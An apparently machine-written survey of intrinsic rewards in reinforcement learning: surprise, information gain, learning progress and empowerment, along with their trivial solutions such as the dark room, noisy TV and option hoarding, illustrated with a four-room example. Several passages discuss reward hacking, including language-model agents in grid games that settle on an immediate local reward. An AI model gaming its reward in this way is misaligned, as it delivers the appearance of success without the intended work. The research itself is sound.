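# Trivial solutions to intrinsic objectives: dark rooms, noisy TVs, hoarded options and self-made predictability

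## What intrinsic objectives reward and what counts as a trivial solution

An intrinsic objective is a reward that an artificial agent computes from its own observations, actions and predictions, without an external task. Different objectives reward the agent for encountering surprises, avoiding them, learning how its world works, or controlling what happens next. Researchers use these rewards in the hope that the agent will explore and gain skills and knowledge. A trivial solution is a behavior that earns the full reward without doing any of this. For example, an agent rewarded for low surprise can stay in a dark room where nothing happens, and an agent rewarded for high surprise can watch television static. These are called the dark room problem and the noisy-TV problem, and other intrinsic objectives have their own trivial solutions.

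### Agents, policies and world models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. The agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually discounted so that distant rewards count for less.

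Many agents also have a world model (or forward model), which predicts the next observation from what the agent has seen and done so far. A world model typically assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and many intrinsic objectives are functions of those probabilities.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It becomes a language-model agent when software carries out some of its output as actions, such as running a command or moving a piece on a grid, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The language model is then the policy. It can also serve as a world model, because it can assign probabilities to descriptions of what an action will cause.

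Most reinforcement learning uses extrinsic rewards, such as the score in a game or the distance to a target, which an expert writes for one task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes two problems with them. The first is that rewards can be sparse. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores only by picking up an object or reaching an exit. An agent that starts by acting randomly almost never does either, so it has nothing to learn from. An engineer can add intermediate rewards by hand, but this takes expertise and often introduces errors. In a navigation task, it can also require solving the task first, because rewarding progress along the shortest path requires knowing that path. The second problem is that what the agent learns is hard to reuse. An agent that has learned to reach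 one spot on a map has to start again when the target moves, whereas a skill such as "go to the far right", learned without any target, can be used for both targets.

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. A student who does mathematics homework out of interest is intrinsically motivated, while one who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. The distinction depends on the reason for acting, not on where the signal comes from, so Aubret and colleagues count hunger as extrinsic even though it arises inside the body. They follow a stricter definition by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, in which an intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information regardless of what they mean. This lets one formula work in many different environments, but the formula has no term for whether the observations are worth having.

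### Surprise, information and control, measured in bits

The surprise (or surprisal) of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave it:

surprise = −log₂ p

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An observation that the model assigned a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits of surprise, and one assigned a probability of 1 has none.

Entropy is the average surprise of a source for an observer with the right probabilities:

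H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) introduces the idea with ten equally likely outcomes, which have an entropy of about 3.32 bits.

Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. Belikov gives an example in which an agent picks 0 or 1 at random, twice, and then sees a 1 if the two choices differed and a 0 if they matched. Together the choices share 1 bit of information with the observation, but neither choice alone shares any, so a reward computed from each action separately would not measure any of the agent's influence.

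Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's probabilities over hypotheses about its world. Write θ for the unknown facts. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, of the new probabilities from the old:

gain = Σ p(θ|after) log₂ [p(θ|after) / p(θ|before)]

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with even odds. A tail shows that the coin is fair, which yields 1 bit. A head only raises the probability of the two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, which yields about 0.08 bits. Tails come up a quarter of the time, so the expected gain from one toss is about 0.31 bits. In general, the expected gain equals the mutual information between the next observation and θ.

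Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sort them into four groups. Someone who sees snow after a forecast of sun may feel surprised because the prediction failed, or because they now trust the forecast less. The paper's terms for these are "prediction surprise" and "information gain surprise". Aubret and colleagues use "surprise" alone to mean the change in beliefs. From here on, surprise means only −log₂ p.

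Surprise and information gain stand in a simple relation, which explains why rewarding surprise goes wrong. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state it as a theorem. Let s be the next observation and h the history so far. If the model predicts as well as its evidence allows, its expected surprise is the entropy H(s|h). By the definition of mutual information, that entropy splits into the part that knowledge of θ would remove and the part that would remain:

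expected surprise = I(s;θ|h) + H(s|h,θ)

The first term is the expected information gain. The second is irreducible noise, the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its world works. For the doubtful coin, the expected surprise of a toss is 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 is information gain and 0.5 is noise. The gain shrinks towards zero as the agent sees more tosses. If the coin turns out to be fair, the noise settles at one bit per toss, so an agent rewarded for surprise can keep tossing it indefinitely.

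The theorem assumes ideal predictions. For an imperfect model, Elmoznino and colleagues add a third term, the nonnegative divergence of the model's predictions from the ideal ones. A region where the model predicts badly therefore produces extra surprise, in addition to any surprise from noise.

Their experiments match the formula. They trained policies to play Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs from feedback on each guess. In the ordinary game the feedback contains no noise, so surprise and information gain coincide, and a policy trained on surprise did nearly as well as possible. In a second version, the program replaced one particular colour, wherever it appeared in a guess, with a random colour before computing the feedback. The policy trained on surprise then did worse than random guessing. Two rewards based on learning progress, meaning improvement in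 prediction, worked well in both versions.

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it later observes. It is the largest mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations that any way of choosing actions could create. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as a channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry, with the agent's actions as input and its sensor readings as output. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the actions can produce. An agent that can step from its square to any of four neighbouring squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

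### Four rooms

A small invented world shows how far apart these objectives lie. It has four rooms.

The dark room never changes. The TV room shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step. In the switch room, the agent can set a switch to any of 32 visible settings at each step. The puzzle room reveals eight unknown yes/no facts, one per step, whatever the agent does, and then shows nothing new.

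The agent's model already contains the odds of the pictures and the effect of every switch setting. It lacks only the eight facts, which are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Empowerment here covers only what the agent's actions can change inside a room within one step, so leaving by the door does not count.

| Room | Surprise (bits per step) | Information gain (bits per step) | One-step empowerment (bits) |
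|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TV room | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch room | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Puzzle room | 1 for eight steps, then 0 | 1 for eight steps, then 0 | 0 |

The TV's log₂ 16 = 4 bits of surprise are all noise, because the model has nothing left to learn about the pictures. The switch has log₂ 32 = 5 bits of empowerment and no surprise, because the model predicts the outcome from the agent's own action. Each puzzle fact carries 1 bit of surprise, all of which is learning.

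An agent that maximises surprise goes to the TV room and stays there. The TV produces more surprise than the puzzle at every step, so a short lifetime or a steep discount does not change the agent's choice. Over a hundred steps, the TV yields 400 bits on average and the puzzle yields 8.

An agent that minimises surprise avoids both of those rooms and is left with a tie between the dark room and the switch room. What breaks the tie is a detail of the formula. The method in *SMiRL* (2019), whose name stands for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, does not predict each state from the last action. It scores a state by its probability under a running estimate of the states the agent has been in so far. Under that rule an agent that spread its time evenly over all 32 settings would incur up to 5 bits of surprise per step, so it does better to leave the switch alone, and the switch room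 becomes a second dark room. (Expected free energy, a broader quantity from neuroscience, also credits information gain and can send the agent to the puzzle first.)

An agent that maximises empowerment picks the switch room and keeps its 5 bits for as long as it stays there, even if it never touches the switch, because empowerment in the standard sense measures what the agent could bring about. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call this potential empowerment and contrast it with effective empowerment, the influence that a particular policy actually exerts. They give the example of a hiker, who can be in control either by climbing to a peak from which many trails lead down and staying there, or by walking down one of the trails. In the switch room, an agent rewarded for effective empowerment would keep moving the switch among all its settings, which is no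 more useful than leaving it alone.

An agent that maximises information gain goes to the puzzle room, which most people would call the sensible choice. It gains 8 bits there, the most it can expect, because observations cannot on average remove more uncertainty than the agent began with. After that, every entry in its column is zero, so it is indifferent between watching the TV, playing with the switch and sitting in the dark. Without a discount, it is also indifferent about when to start the puzzle, as long as eight steps remain.

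### True optima, local traps and errors in the reward

A degenerate optimum is behaviour that scores highest under an objective, or that the agent cannot easily improve on, but that achieves nothing the designers wanted from the objective. Whether a behaviour is degenerate therefore depends on the designers' purpose as well as the formula. An idle agent in a solved puzzle room has succeeded if the designers wanted the eight facts, but failed if they wanted an agent that keeps finding things to do.

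Whether an intrinsic objective leads to a trivial solution depends on the environment as much as on the purpose. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained one agent to minimise surprise and another to maximise it in two simple games. In a maze where nothing moved by itself, the minimiser stood still, which is a dark-room solution, while the maximiser found its way around and reached the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimiser learned to catch them, because each catch removed a source of disorder, and the maximiser learned to leave them alone. Neither agent was rewarded for reaching goals or catching butterflies.

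Researchers often discuss such cases as examples of reward hacking, which covers any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment leaves a loophole, such as a bug, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. The noisy TV is a borderline case because the problem can be attributed either to a formula that rewards noise or to an environment that contains a source of it.

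Anyone trying to repair a stuck agent needs to know why it is stuck, because the same unproductive behaviour can be a true optimum of the stated objective, a local optimum that learning has failed to escape, or the result of an error in the agent's estimate of its reward.

The surprise maximiser in the TV room and the empowerment maximiser at its switch have both reached the global optimum of their objectives. The table shows this by arithmetic alone, and better learning would only bring the agents there sooner. A fix has to change the objective or the world. Belikov describes an empowerment-driven agent that gets stuck on a switch with many settings, in a section titled "Local Optima". That label would be wrong in the four-room world, because no room offers more than the switch's 5 bits and an agent that explored every room would return to it.

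An agent caught in a local trap can look from the outside like one that has found a trivial solution. For example, an information seeker that starts in the dark room may never learn to open the door because of bad luck in its early attempts. It earns nothing, although it could earn 8 bits next door. Its objective is sound, but it hasn't explored enough.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a classroom demonstration of the difference between a trap and a true optimum. An agent on a grid of 25 squares earns 10 points for reaching a goal eight steps away, and two pits closer to the start end the episode with a penalty. Students change the penalty into a reward. When a pit gives 5 points, the agent ends up in a pit in all ten training runs, even though the best policy, which can be computed exactly on a grid this small, is to walk to the goal. After discounting and step costs, the goal is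 worth 6.38 and the pit about 4.0, but the agent kept falling into the pit before it could learn what the goal was worth. Jueng reports first misreading this case as reward hacking. When a pit gives 20 points, the agent again ends up there in all ten runs, but now this is the best policy, with a value of 16.86. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of about 7.77.

Language-model agents can fall into local traps for a different reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports training language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games. In one game, Boat Race, the best policy is to complete laps of a course. The models found a strategy that earned an immediate local reward. The training method, which compares whole attempts and strengthens the better ones, reinforced that strategy, and no attempt ever completed laps. Unlike ordinary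 beginners, who get stuck through inexperience, these models could read the grid from the start and headed straight for the nearest reward, skipping the trial and error that might have found something better. Larger models explored no better. Both this study and Jueng's used ordinary task rewards, but the distinction also applies to intrinsic ones, although outside toy worlds nobody can compute the best policy for comparison.

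Intrinsic objectives are especially prone to errors in the reward itself, because mutual information and information gain usually have to be estimated by a network that is still learning, whereas a game score can be read directly. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) examined agents that learn a set of distinguishable skills. A second network, the discriminator, predicts which skill the agent is executing from its behaviour, and the agent's reward rises with the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct skill. With 32 equally likely skills, the reward ranges from 0 bits for a blind guess to 5 bits for a perfect one.

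Suppose such an agent is in the switch room, with a discriminator that has seen only four of the settings. When the agent first tries a fifth, the discriminator guesses badly and the reward is low, even though the true objective favours using a new setting for a new skill. A few repetitions would train the discriminator, but the low reward discourages the agent from repeating the setting. Strouse and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary failures of exploration, which can occur even when the reward is fixed and correct. Their remedy is to train several discriminators and add a bonus wherever their predictions differ, since these differences indicate a lack of data and shrink as data arrive. With the bonus, agents learned more skills in a small grid world and across a suite of 57 Atari games.

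Errors in estimating an intrinsic objective can also favour trivial solutions. Belikov analyses a common shortcut for estimating an agent's control, which compares the real next states with next states shuffled at random from a whole batch of experience. Because the shuffled states come from across the batch, the estimate measures how well the current state and action together predict the next state. It is high wherever the next state is predictable, even if the action makes no difference. An agent meant to be rewarded for control is then partly rewarded for predictability, and its policy may settle into a few states that are easy to predict.

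Better networks will not remove every error in estimating mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proved that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information, estimated from N samples without assumptions about the distribution, cannot exceed the order of ln N. The number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the number of bits to be confirmed. This matters little for a switch with 32 settings, but it may matter for a robot whose movements change every pixel of a camera image.

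## Curious machines and the pull of noise, 1991 to 2010

Artificial curiosity began as a way to improve world models. Around 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, was working with pairs of neural networks in which a controller chose actions and a world model predicted their results. The controller learned from the model's predictions, while the model learned only from the situations the controller got into. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes how this can lead to a "deadlock", in which the controller keeps repeating the action that an imperfect model rates best, so the model never learns what the other actions do. To improve the model, Schmidhuber suggested giving the controller extra reward whenever the model's predictions turned out to be wrong.

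### Rewarding prediction error

Schmidhuber built this idea into a working design in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). In its simplest form, the curiosity reward is proportional to the error:

reward = size of the model's prediction error

The world model had an extra output that learned to predict the size of the model's own error, and the controller learned to choose actions that raised this output. Boredom needs no separate mechanism, because the model trains on whatever the controller finds. As the model's errors there shrink, the reward fades and the controller moves on to something the model cannot yet predict.

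Rewarding the controller for the model's errors works only if those errors shrink as the model learns. Schmidhuber pointed out this flaw himself in a second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there and the controller keeps collecting reward, even though the model cannot improve. He also noted that an agent rewarded for error has no reason to learn easier things before harder ones.

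Deterministic events can also trap a curious machine if it cannot predict them. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe a robot that might keep running fast into a wall because each bounce is different. The bounces obey the laws of mechanics, but the robot does not know enough about the wall and its own body to predict them.

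### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's replacement was to reward the fall in error instead of the error. He added a confidence network, which receives the same input as the world model and learns how large an error to expect there. After each step both networks train on what has just happened. The reward is the expected error before this training minus the expected error after it, and the agent maximises

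E[ Σ γ^(t−t₀) × (expected error before training − expected error after training) ]

The sum runs over steps t from the present step t₀ onwards, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The differences can be negative, so the agent loses reward if the expected error rises.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe the change as one from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

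The two rewards are easier to compare in bits, where prediction error is simply surprise. Elmoznino and colleagues write learning progress as the fall in the surprise of an observation s, where p_old is the probability that the model gave to s beforehand and p_new is the probability it would give to s after learning from it:

learning progress = log₂ p_new(s) − log₂ p_old(s)

In the TV room of the four-room world, the model gives each picture the same probability after it appears as before, so the 4 bits of surprise bring no learning progress. In the puzzle room, the probability of each answer rises from 1/2 to 1 once the model has recorded it, which is 1 bit of progress. An agent rewarded for progress therefore chooses the puzzle over the TV.

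Schmidhuber also described a version that replaced the confidence network with one that learned to predict how each training step would change the world model's output. The reward was the absolute size of the predicted change. Static pushes the model's output one way and then the other, so the predicted change averages out to nearly zero.

His test used an artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster with the new reward than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve. The test compared the new reward only with random exploration, so it did not show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

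### An agent that seeks out the random state

Four years later Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, replaced the fall in error with measures of information gain. Their agent estimated transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state had led to each next state. Its reward was how much a new observation changed these estimates. They tried three measures of that change: the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, the change in entropy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

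The smaller of their two test worlds had ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states, every action had a fixed result, while in the tenth, every action sent the agent to a random state. The agent learned to reach the tenth state as fast as it could from any other state.

The researchers wanted this behaviour, though it resembles that of an agent stuck at a noisy TV, because the odds in the random state were nearly all there was to learn. The curious agents' estimates were worse at first. After 1,024 steps, the total divergence between the estimated and true probabilities was about 3 for random exploration and above 65 for the curious agents. By 16,384 steps the curious agents were ahead, and after 262,144 steps their divergence was 0.35, against 1.07 for random exploration. In a second world with 100 states, random exploration needed 1.6 billion steps to reach a level of knowledge that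 the curious agent reached in 26 million.

The reward for visiting the random state does fade. With the sum of absolute differences, it is roughly 1.8/c for an action that the agent has already tried c times there. An action with a fixed result earns no reward, because Storck and colleagues set the reward for a first trial to zero and later trials leave the estimate unchanged. The agent is therefore rewarded only for learning the odds of uncertain results, not for learning a fact that a single trial reveals.

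### Robots that moved from easy to hard

Oudeyer and colleagues took learning progress to robots, where no two situations are ever exactly alike. A robot that compares its latest errors with its errors a few moments ago may be comparing two different activities. Switching from something hard to predict to something easy then looks like learning, and Oudeyer and colleagues argued that such a robot would concentrate on the switches instead of the activities. (An agent that adds up its rewards over a long time should gain little from this, since it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.)

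Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, stores the robot's experiences and, as they accumulate, splits them into regions of similar situations and actions. Each region has its own predictor and record of past errors, so the system compares errors only between similar experiences. The robot considers a set of possible actions and checks how fast the error has recently been falling in each action's region. It usually picks the action with the fastest fall, but sometimes chooses at random.

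The first experiment simulated a two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot set its wheel speeds, emitted a sound and tried to predict how far away the toy would then be. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random, making it equivalent to a noisy TV. Sounds in another range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In the remaining range the toy stood still, and the distance depended on the wheel speeds.

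The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump, the easiest case. After mastering that, it turned to the stationary toy. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. Oudeyer and colleagues also made a comparison that was missing in 1991, by running a robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error. That robot spent time in situations where there was nothing useful to learn, and it learned about the stationary toy more slowly than the robot that followed progress.

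In the second experiment, they placed a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, hit with a leg, or crouch and bite, and it could sense whether an object was in view, in its mouth or swinging in front of it. In one run, it began with random movements and then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, whether or not anything was there, and after that it hit in all directions. Then it looked closely around one of the objects, repeatedly bit the toy it could bite, and finally hit the toy it could hit.

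Because each run took hours, the researchers also built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. In 34 per cent of the runs, the simulated robot went through the full progression from looking, to aimless biting and hitting, to successful biting and hitting. It reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of regular successful hitting in 78 per cent, though nobody had programmed either as a goal. The experiment could not show whether learning progress favours useful knowledge over useless knowledge, because the designers had chosen the movements, sensors and toys, and the robot's world contained little else.

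### Compression progress

Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, gave the idea its most general form. A model that predicts well can also compress. Someone who has the model needs only a list of its mistakes to reconstruct everything the agent has observed. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to write down the model p together with its mistakes on the history h. The reward is the number of bits saved by the latest change to the model:

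reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

The history h includes the newest observation, and both models have to be tested on all of it.

Total darkness and pure static are both boring by this measure, as Schmidhuber had also pointed out in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007). An unchanging dark view soon compresses to almost nothing, after which it can't be compressed further, and static can't be compressed at all. His example of what lies between these extremes is a world where every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains a source of noise. The best policy is to keep opening red boxes, including ones the agent has never seen before.

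An agent can also earn this reward while standing still, by finding a better way to compress what it has already seen. It can therefore keep earning reward in a dark room for some time, as long as it can still compress its old observations further.

What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical method, yet a short program generates all of them. A compressor would be rewarded for finding that program, but one too weak to find it would treat the digits as noise.

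In the puzzle room, compression progress gives a different answer from the formula in bits used above. Eight independent yes/no answers cannot be compressed if they appear only once and don't help predict anything else, because writing them into the model takes as many bits as listing them as mistakes. Learning them therefore earns no reward.

Measuring this reward exactly takes more computation the longer the agent has lived. Schmidhuber acknowledged that all the systems built by then had looked at only part of the history, and he suggested leaving some of the testing to occasional "sleep" phases. Computation is still an obstacle in 2026, and Elmoznino and colleagues are trying to avoid it with models that learn from their context without retraining.

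One of Schmidhuber's earlier systems, developed between 1997 and 2002, avoided testing on the full history by using two competing modules. Either module could propose an experiment, written as a small program, and bet on its outcome. If the other made a contrary prediction, the system ran the experiment and transferred reward from the loser to the winner. Neither module can expect to gain by betting on a fair coin or on a fact that both already know, so they have no lasting incentive to seek out noise or repeat what they have learned.

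### How learning progress can go wrong

Rewarding learning progress removes the attraction of a television whose odds the agent already knows, but some attraction remains if the agent still has to learn them. Suppose it estimates the odds by counting, starting with a count of one for each of the 16 pictures. The first picture it sees yields about 0.91 bits of learning progress. After a thousand pictures, each new one yields only about 0.02 bits on average, but the estimates never become exact and the total progress has no upper limit. An agent with no better source of reward would therefore keep watching and refining useless estimates.

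Storck and colleagues observed this behaviour in their agent, which kept returning to the random state to refine its estimates, although this was the aim in their environment. In separate experiments where the agent also had an external task, curiosity helped it collect reward faster in one environment and slowed it down in another.

The defence is that an agent will eventually leave a fading reward for any better source of learning. This is true as long as the agent has such a source and can find it. Schmidhuber granted that it is always possible to design an environment where curiosity does harm, or "can indeed kill the cat". He also noted that ordinary reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to handle rewards that vanish as the agent learns. He criticised Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity for looking only one step ahead, which makes it favour small, immediate progress over a large discovery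 that takes longer to reach. Oudeyer and colleagues had chosen this limit on purpose, to separate the effects of their reward from those of a more complicated learning method.

Oudeyer and colleagues argued from the formula, without testing it, that measuring progress by comparing the error on a situation before and after experiencing it fails for methods that learn from a single example. Such a method can memorise a screen of static and then "predict" that same screen perfectly, which would earn the full 4 bits for every picture in the TV room. Compression progress avoids this problem because it counts the length of the model, and memorising a screen of static lengthens the model by as much as it shortens the encoding of the screen.

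An agent rewarded for improving its model could also exploit forgetting, by going back to learn the same things again. In his early work on paired networks, Schmidhuber had already warned that a model may overwrite what it knows about one part of the world when the controller moves to another. For example, an agent whose model has space for only eight facts could move back and forth between two puzzle rooms that show the same facts on every visit. Each move would earn it 8 bits of reward, and this could continue forever. None of these early experiments found an agent doing this.

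Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to prevent such forgetting. Schmidhuber's rule of testing both models on the whole history also helps, because forgetting then lowers the agent's reward. But the rule does not always stop the agent from earning reward by going back and forth. If the model forgets one old fact for each new one it learns, a round trip still earns 8 bits, because each return adds new observations that the overwritten model gets wrong.

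Errors in measuring progress can make static look learnable. Oudeyer and colleagues warned that the difference between two single prediction errors depends heavily on chance. On pure static, that difference typically varies about 1.4 times as much as the errors do. Their usual settings average about 25 errors and compare averages 15 steps apart, which reduces the variation to about a fifth of that of the errors. A robot that always picks the highest estimated progress will still pick static now and then.

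Schmidhuber replied that his 1991 system was built to handle random fluctuations, which produce small changes that cancel out, and that testing on the whole history removes the problem. His first point holds on average, but less well early in learning. In the 1991 design the reward comes from the confidence network, so if that network initially overestimates the prediction error for the television, correcting the estimate counts as progress even though the predictions are no better. This false progress should be temporary, since each new observation of the static brings the estimate closer to the true error. In the simulation with the toy, the robot's averaged estimates were accurate enough to keep it away from the random sounds for most of the run.

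## Empowerment and the hoarding of options, 2005 to 2014

Curiosity rewards fade once an agent has nothing left to learn. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* proposed a reward that lasts as long as the agent can influence what it senses. They called this influence empowerment, and advised "everything else being equal, keep your options open" for an agent with nothing particular to do.

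One wrong action can kill an animal, and evolution corrects a species' behaviour mainly through such deaths. *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, argued that this feedback is too sparse, because the populations available to evolution are often very small. It argued that animals would do better with a built-in signal that immediately rates their present situation and works for any body in any habitat. It suggested that several familiar signals all reflect a gain in options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Strategy in the board game Othello improved sharply once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

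Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, limited the claim to situations where an animal has no more specific drive. A bacterium eventually uses its sugar to divide, and people do spend money, but an agent motivated only by empowerment has no other goal to use its options for.

### Computing empowerment

For a horizon of n steps, the channel capacity that defines empowerment is:

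E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, S is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. In the usual version, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, without checking its sensors between actions.

On an open grid, an agent with four moves has 2 bits of one-step empowerment. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave it in place, so it has only three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. If the agent can also stand still, an open square offers five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. With that option, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps, which is 13 squares (3.70 bits) for two steps and 61 squares (5.93 bits) for five.

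These figures assume that the agent knows where it starts. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* considers an agent on an endless grid that senses its coordinates after moving but does not know them beforehand. "Up" and "down" could then each produce any reading, so the agent's empowerment falls from 2 bits to zero.

Memory matters in a similar way in Belikov's two-action world, where the final reading shows only whether the agent's two choices differed, so that each choice alone carries 0 bits and the pair carries 1. The chain rule for mutual information shows where the bit comes from:

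I(A₁, A₂; S) = I(A₁; S) + I(A₂; S | A₁) = 0 + 1

An agent that remembers its first choice can fully control the reading with its second, but one that forgets and evaluates each step separately would rate this world no higher than a dark room.

Counting outcomes works only when the result of each action is certain. A two-way switch that moves to the chosen position 90 per cent of the time offers 0.53 bits instead of 1. For larger noisy worlds, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, then measures how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It raises the probability of the sequences that differ more, lowers the others, and repeats these steps until the capacity stops changing. The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon, since an agent with five actions has almost ten million possible ten-step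 sequences.

### Static, darkness and a flash of light

Neither static nor darkness attracts an empowerment maximiser. In the TV room of the four-room world, the agent's action does not help predict the picture, so the mutual information between them is 4 − 4 = 0 bits. In the dark room it is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. Noise that scrambles the results of the agent's actions lowers its empowerment, so the agent has a reason to move away.

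However, the agent does not have to do anything useful with its control. *Empowerment* describes a creature that lives in total darkness. If eyes have a drawback, evolution towards higher empowerment will remove them. But if the creature can produce a flash that it can see, choosing whether to flash can add as much as 1 bit of empowerment, so evolution will keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash serves no purpose.

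Indifference to noise also has a drawback, because an agent cannot easily tell noise from its own ignorance. An agent with no data about an unexplored place cannot predict what would happen there, so it estimates that it would have little control and stays away, whereas a curious agent would explore. Salge, Glackin and Polani therefore describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity in their 2013 survey *Empowerment*. Empowerment ranks situations that the agent already understands.

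### Boxes, pendulums and staircases

In their first experiments, Klyubin and colleagues mapped the empowerment of every square around a box on an open grid. With a horizon of five steps and no box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box blocked some paths and lowered it to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose among about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was again the same everywhere. These results did not depend on programming in what a box was or whether boxes were good. In a maze of 100 squares, empowerment tended to be highest in squares with a short average distance to all the others.

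An agent that follows such a map one step at a time stops when no neighbouring square has higher empowerment. Systems that cannot stand still do better. Salge and colleagues report simulations in which a motor-driven pendulum swings itself up, over several swings if necessary, and balances upright. Its momentum carries it through states of lower empowerment on the way. The upright position has high empowerment because a small push in either direction has large and predictable effects. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a preference for such unstable balancing points as a general feature of empowerment.

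The most elaborate of the early agents rebuilt their surroundings. Salge and colleagues put them in a small world modelled on the game Minecraft, where they could pick up, carry, place and destroy blocks of earth. On each turn, the program simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from every state the agent could reach next. It counted the different locations where these sequences ended and chose the action that led to the highest count.

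An agent that could climb one block at a time dug holes and built staircases. A flying agent removed the blocks in the middle of its world because they only got in its way. When a stream of lava divided the world, the climbing agent usually placed a block over it and crossed. It also avoided the lava, even though dying carried no penalty, because a dead agent's actions all have the same result and its empowerment is therefore zero. In another world, lava slowly covered the ground. No agent died in about 50 runs, and some dug caves or stopped the flow with dams and trenches.

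These results show that one formula can produce sensible behaviour in different bodies, but the experimenters' choices helped. They gave the agents a perfect model of the world and counted outcomes only by location, which directed the agents towards mobility. If the count had included the arrangement of the blocks, an agent could have raised its score by having loose blocks to rearrange.

### Camping and hoarding

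On an otherwise empty plain, an agent maximizing empowerment does best to walk to the pushable box and stay beside it. This is an early hint of empowerment's best-known trivial solution. Belikov calls it "camping on a toy", and his own example is a switch with many settings. He compares the attraction to that of computer games, which also offer many situations under the player's control.

As in the switch room, an agent can camp without playing with the toy, because empowerment depends on the state the agent is in, not on what it does there. The block-world agents settled down in the same way. In one typical run, the climbing agent reached the top of its staircase after about 700 turns and more or less stayed there. Agents facing rising lava most often built a small island, sometimes of a single block, and then did nothing.

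The clearest case of option hoarding is the agent that could not climb. It usually spent the whole run on the surface, where it had nine positions available. The program also counted the positions below, because the agent could dig down to them. But it could never have come back up, so digging would have lost it the surface positions and left it with fewer options.

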